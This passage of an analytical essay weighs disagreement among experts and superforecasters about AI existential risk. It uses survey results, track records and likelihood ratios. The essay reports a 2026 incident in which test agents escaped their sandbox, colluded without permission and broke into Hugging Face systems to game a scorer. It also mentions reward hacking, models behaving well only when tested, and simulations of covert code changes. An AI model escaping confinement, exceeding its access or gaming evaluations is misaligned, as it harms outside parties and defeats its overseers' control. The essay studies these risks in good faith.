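The second attempt addresses part of that objection. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while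 the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The 11 to 11 split doesn't show how most readers would judge the argument, because the institute chose equal numbers from each side. The lack of movement is more informative, since it makes ignorance of the other side's case a poor explanation for the disagreement. Opponents who work together also fairly often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about such projects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

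But persistent disagreement doesn't prove that one group misread the argument, because the groups may have started with different estimates of the risk. Suppose both judged that the argument was four times as likely to look this strong if a catastrophe was coming as if one wasn't. If one group had started at about 6% and the other at about 0.03%, they would still end at 20% and 0.12% respectively.

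The institute found some support for this explanation. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

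The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theory with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such theory helps to predict the future. One commenter under the institute's summary suggested that this was because anyone who expects a break with history has to offer a theory, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. Another replied that this was probably right, but that an argument that fails to sway smart people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough to outweigh the poor record of complicated predictions.

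Both comments have some merit, because a general distrust of long arguments would protect the sceptics from many bad ones but also lead them to reject a good one. To know how much evidence their rejection provides, a reader would need to know how they treat long arguments that later prove correct.

### The results published in 2026

Superforecasters seem at least as worried as experts about some AI risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a later survey, from May and June 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. This resembles the earlier pattern, in which superforecasters found serious failures more plausible than the step from failure to permanent loss of control. However, the two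 results involve different people and questions, and an event that kills 50 people is far from an existential catastrophe.

AI Impacts published the largest recent survey in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues in 2023, received answers from about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents for the analysis. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in the previous survey, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

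At a threshold of 10%, AI researchers are split almost exactly in half. If we treat them as equally reliable and independent, that split implies they are barely more reliable than a coin flip. At a threshold of 25%, most reject the claim, and the same reasoning makes them 74% reliable. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the respondents weren't all judging the same argument. Each answered a question about the future using whatever they knew in December 2024, when AI Impacts collected the answers. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

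The respondents' forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities suggest that their answers about risk are also sensitive to wording. They expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098. Portfolio reports that the reasons for this 56-year gap are unclear. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in an earlier round and later regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

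In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts showed researchers an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. This response covers only one possible part of the case for AI risk, but it is closer to what the model of shared evidence requires than an estimate of the probability of extinction is.

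People may also state different probabilities without disagreeing. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with one side known to have a star and three others that might have one. Someone could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident she is that a star will come up, counting only the side she knows about, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. If some people count unknown dangers, like the three uncertain sides, and others ignore them, their estimates of AI risk can differ widely even though they know the same things.

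The spread in worried researchers' estimates is also a poor measure of their reliability, because they were answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate a slowdown.

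### What a track record can show

Since no one can check people's verdicts on the risk claim, one could look at their record on settled questions. Suppose again that an endorser is equally likely to be skilled at judging the argument (90% reliable) or guessing (50%). If 80% of skilled people and 40% of guessers do well at forecasting AI progress, a good record raises the probability that he is skilled to 67%. His expected reliability rises from 70% to 77%, and the likelihood ratio of his endorsement from 2.3 to 3.3. But if guessers forecast progress as well as skilled people, his record should make no difference.

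The connection between accuracy on near-term AI questions and good judgment about the argument for AI risk seems fairly weak. Questions about next year's AI systems mainly test the first of Carlsmith's premises, and the superforecasters disagreed with him mostly about the last three. A forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still misjudge whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time.

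Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the top questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Yet the participants' answers implied that settling a top question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much anyone should trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100.

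Machine learning researchers' forecasts are indirect evidence of how well they judge the argument for AI risk. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. Their estimates were 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042 respectively. This suggests that they have tended to underestimate progress, although there were only three revisions and the respondents changed between surveys. It supports moving their forecasts earlier, but it doesn't show whether they are right about people's ability to control powerful AI.

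Sceptics have also made predictions that others can check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of claims about AI, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. Ren and his co-authors gave a 60% chance that it would do so by the end of November 2026. A success for either side would be some evidence about who understands the technology, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will seek power.

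Garfinkel applied this kind of test to Yudkowsky, whose risk estimates influence many people in AI safety. He argued in a forum post that Yudkowsky had repeatedly made dramatic and overconfident predictions, beginning in his late teens and early twenties with the view that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel thought this record roughly cancelled out Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject, so people should still consider his estimates but give them no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

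Garfinkel later admitted that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He had listed the ones that came to mind first and labelled them as cherry-picked. The selection matters because someone who is right 85% of the time still makes about three mistakes in twenty predictions, and a critic who lists only those three can make a good record look terrible. Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic predictions, because the early prediction so closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI now.

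A critic in the comments replied that people who break new ground should expect a mixed record, and that many others have cleaner records only because they never made big claims. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker doesn't mean others should adopt your probabilities. That seems right. Originality is a good reason to read someone's arguments carefully, but a reader who has already read them and wants to know how far to trust the thinker's figure of, say, 95% needs evidence that events the thinker calls 95% likely usually happen, and a handful of remembered predictions can't provide it.

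### Informed people who reject the argument

Unlike many of the researchers in Field's survey, Carlsmith's sceptical reviewers knew the standard argument well, and they stated where they thought it failed.

Thorstad gave a 75% chance that the systems in question will be feasible by 2070, but only a 0.1% chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a 0.5% chance that humans will permanently lose power. He wanted more positive reasons to believe that agents with different goals would all seek power. Garfinkel also doubted this claim, at least as Carlsmith stated it, and thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that people can't learn to build such capable systems without also learning a good deal about the systems' goals. He gave only a 10% chance that they will be feasible by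 2070.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the weakness came later in the argument. He expected several competing AI systems instead of one dominant system, and thought people could correct failures with the help of computer security, control over computing power, and AI itself. He made exceptions for a sudden leap in capability and for many systems deceiving people together over a long period. He also thought that systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from human ones.

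Kokotajlo and Soares disputed this optimism about correction. Kokotajlo wrote that much of it depends on warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and that there are many ways suitable ones might never happen. Soares thought that only a narrow range of capability would produce them, and that society wouldn't respond adequately even if they happened. He added that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't especially hard. This part of the dispute is largely about how companies and governments behave under pressure, a subject on which machine learning researchers have no special expertise. Readers choosing whom to trust might do better to consult people who have studied industrial accidents or arms control.

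Other informed critics dispute the predicted catastrophe itself. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, responds to the fear that AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus. He compares making one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one part out of order ruins the whole thing, and says drug design would be easy if biology were more forgiving. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, and Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Larsen and Soares explain who or what might do the work, but they don't fully answer Xing's point that it would probably fail. A worried reader could respond that a superintelligent system might be much better at biology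 than people are, but the case then depends heavily on that premise about its capability.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more basic objection in the same article. She says that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, and she thinks predictions of doom are not. This is a fair objection to a bare probability of extinction, since nobody would be left to record the extinction. It applies less well to the separate steps of the argument. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration named demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour that would make them more worried, and the worried participants agreed that years of progress without such behaviour would make them less worried.

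## How far the shared evidence could mislead a perfect judge

In the running example, a reader who starts at 20% can't get past 50%, because the ideal reading favours the risk claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. But the second figure, the false-alarm rate, was invented. The real argument's rate depends on how often people in a world where advanced AI is safe would have an equally good argument that it is dangerous.

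The table keeps the 80% figure and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Ceiling for a reader who starts at 20% | Ceiling for a reader who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 40% | 33% | 10% |
| 60% | 25% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

### Mistakes in the argument and gaps in the evidence

Some bad arguments contain a mistake that a reader can find. For example, someone might reason that most possible goals would give an AI system a reason to seek power, so the systems that companies build will seek power. This doesn't follow, because training doesn't pick at random from all possible goals. One careful reader may notice the mistake, and a hundred are more likely to. A perfect judge would always notice it, so mistakes of this kind don't affect the ceiling.

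But to fill the gap, people would have to know what goals training produces, and they can't learn that by rereading the argument. Adding more readers doesn't help if the evidence they need is missing or the evidence they have is unrepresentative.

A 2026 investigation gives an example of missing evidence. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated with each other without permission and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they told OpenAI partway through that their data had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them fuller transcripts. Some gaps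 remained because OpenAI had chosen which dates the investigators could examine and the data left out a small fraction of the agents' activity, and having more people read the published report would not fill them.

Unrepresentative evidence is harder to notice. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading AI models covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. These are real failures, but the researchers built the scenarios. If a fairly harmless model misbehaved in one of every 200 such scenarios, a team that tried 1,000 of them would have about five alarming cases to publish. To judge what the cases show about ordinary use, a reader would need to know how many scenarios the team tried and how closely they resemble real work.

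### Why the ceiling might be low

Much of the standard argument is conceptual. It concerns what any capable agent with long-term goals would have reason to do, and people could write it down before anyone had built such an agent. Whether trained systems turn out to be docile or dangerous, thinkers would have had nearly the same material to reason from, and would probably have come up with nearly the same argument. To the extent that this is true, the false-alarm rate is close to 80%, and the argument should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

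*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. She could use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared an AI catastrophe with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

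She could also use a reliable model. Nobody has observed the largest asteroid impacts, but scientists understand the physics well enough to estimate their frequency from thousands of smaller ones. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She badly exaggerates very rare risks, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under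 another. Scoring can even favor an unsure forecaster who errs on the high side, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

This thought experiment matters most when one person estimates a probability of 1% and another estimates one in a million. If someone regularly gave a 30% chance to things that almost never happened, a few dozen forecasts would be enough to show her error. But that track record, like others, would show little about how well she judges the risk of an AI catastrophe.

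### Unreliable evidence and low probabilities

The strongest reply is that unreliable evidence should leave a reader's estimate unchanged, not reduce it to zero. If the argument for the risk claim were worthless, someone who first gave the claim a 20% probability should still give it 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor's critique doesn't show that she should have started lower. If nobody has suitable past cases or a reliable model, a starting estimate of 0.1% needs as much defence as one of 20%.

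Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and say that doing so would probably increase existential risk. A commenter under the essay asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts about the subject are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, on the grounds that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for governments, but a reader who wants to know whether the claim is true has to consider errors in both directions.

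Other writers share the worry about evidence but still support making estimates. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET brief with the die example, Lohn (2026) agrees that empirical evidence is scarce but says that expert judgment may still be the best evidence available. He recommends expressing uncertainty in other ways alongside probabilities. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), writing as an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities even for rare or unique events. One reason, according to the forum summary of her essay, is that numbers let others check who predicts AI progress well.

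A reader doesn't need to know the exact false-alarm rate, either. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, she can use the average, 40%, which gives a ceiling of 33%. Learning the true rate would still be useful, because it would move the ceiling to 50% or 25%.

### What the Hugging Face incident changed

The argument has also become easier to test, because companies now run systems that can pursue a task for days. Unlike adding more readers of the same arguments, observing these systems can change how accurate a perfect judge could be.

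I assume that, if the claim is true, there was a 60% probability of something like the Hugging Face incident happening by the autumn of 2026. The argument's steps about misaligned goals and power-seeking both suggest that accidents of this kind would happen. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had also said in advance that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more worried, so the link between such incidents and the argument wasn't invented afterwards.

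The incident could also have happened if the claim is false, because companies that eventually learn to control AI may well have accidents like this first. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", which arose because some tasks were impossible, the agents were very persistent and they led each other astray with their messages. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, has been a problem for years and occurs in all current frontier models. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later tested them with ChatGPT's settings, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

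If the incident had a 20% probability when the claim is false, its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds at the ceiling then go from 4:4 to 12:4, which raises the ceiling from 50% to 75%. A sceptic who thinks such an accident was 40% likely in a safe world would use a ratio of 1.5 and get a ceiling of 60%.

METR's findings give some support to the higher ratio. About 1,200 agents communicated with each other, about 700 joined the attack, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. On either account, they were trying to get a good score. The incident is therefore better evidence that AI systems will use forbidden means than that they have long-term goals of their own.

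It is even weaker evidence about the step that the superforecasters doubted most, from serious failures to a permanent loss of control. Both sides would expect people at this stage to notice failures late and then correct them, which is roughly what happened. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. OpenAI didn't detect signs of the July attack until about six days after it ended. The next day, it connected those signs to Hugging Face, warned the company and began to contain the problem.

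How surprised people were is a poor guide to the likelihood ratio. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about, including the number of agents and what they were after. These details surprised her even though she already expected very rapid progress in AI. If the details had a 3% chance of occurring when the risk claim is true and a 1% chance when it is false, the ratio is 3. If they had a 3% chance either way, they are just as surprising but don't change the probability of the claim.

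One commenter under Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency", namely that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This may be right, but it isn't comforting, because under the standard argument, too, systems would do harmful things because they help with some other goal.

### Reassuring findings

The simplest reassuring observation is that no AI catastrophe has happened. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that this only modestly offsets the growth of the underlying risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, similarly argues that a count of deaths from AI would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about. If the chance of getting to October 2026 without a catastrophe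 was 99% in a dangerous world and practically 100% in a safe one, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe is 0.99.

Test results are more informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic also added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which makes the result more relevant to what happened at OpenAI.

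Good scores are more likely if companies can make AI safe, but still fairly likely if they can't. Developers train models to do better on the problems they know how to detect, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists test awareness among its limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of an earlier assessment, and says the assessment was in places more reassuring than its evidence justified. If results like those of Opus 5.5 had an 80% chance in a safe world and a 60% chance in a dangerous one, their likelihood ratio would be 0.75. Multiplying this by the incident's ratio of 3 gives 2.25, which would raise the ceiling in the running example from 50% to 69% instead of 75%.

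Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which summarizes the company's pre-release tests, also gives an overall verdict that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low. This is less reassuring than it seems, because it concerns present models, which could pose little risk even if later ones will be dangerous. The verdict also depends partly on Anthropic's alignment tests, so a reader who has counted the audit should not count the verdict as a separate result.

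The word "remains" also hides a recent change. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for Anthropic in October that the risk from its deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company still used "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July. By 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk "low rather than very low". A low rating is still reassuring, but it is worrying that the rating has risen.

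### A rough estimate

An argument this conceptual probably warrants a false-alarm rate nearer 40% than 20%. At 40%, someone who starts at 20% has a ceiling of 33% before the 2026 observations. If the incident has a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3, and the audit has one of 0.75, the ceiling is now between 36% and 53%. For someone who starts at 5%, it is between 11% and 19%. Those who think the argument would seldom look this good in a safe world can keep the false-alarm rate at 20%, and if they start at 20%, their ceiling is between 53% and 69%.

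None of these figures was measured, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. But the calculation shows that the choice of starting point matters more than anything that happened in the summer of 2026.

More incidents would raise the ceiling only up to a point. If AI systems often cheat in 75% of dangerous worlds and 25% of safe ones, learning that they often cheat multiplies the odds of danger by 3. Once people are sure of that fact, another case adds nothing. Evidence on a different step would help more, such as a test of whether developers can find and remove a hidden goal that another team has deliberately trained into a model.

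### The same report, read by everyone

Anyone can read the reports on the Hugging Face incident, and many who do will become more worried. A reader who starts at the original ceiling of 50% and gives the incident a likelihood ratio of 3 moves to 75%. Ten other people then read the same reports and say they now accept the risk claim. She should stay at 75%, because the reports caused their endorsements and she has already counted the reports. If she instead doubled her odds for each endorsement, she would be more than 99.9% sure.

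Cotra's post is one example. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Someone who has already counted the investigation as evidence should not count her alarm separately, except to the extent that it reflects transcripts outsiders can't read. Anthropic's change of rating from "very low" to "low" is another example. The company says it made the change because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, so someone who has counted those incidents should not also count the change.

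It isn't always easy to tell what caused an endorsement. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Some employees probably signed because of the news, while others would have signed a month earlier. Only the second group was judging the older argument.

New endorsements can still help a reader who isn't sure she has understood the reports. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the reports are three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and a 30% chance that they are equally likely in both, her credence should be about 68%. Careful readers who agree that the reports are alarming can move her from 68% towards 75%, but not beyond. The same limit applies to good news. If a hundred people become less worried after reading the audit of Opus 5.5, they are all relying on one company's tests of one model.
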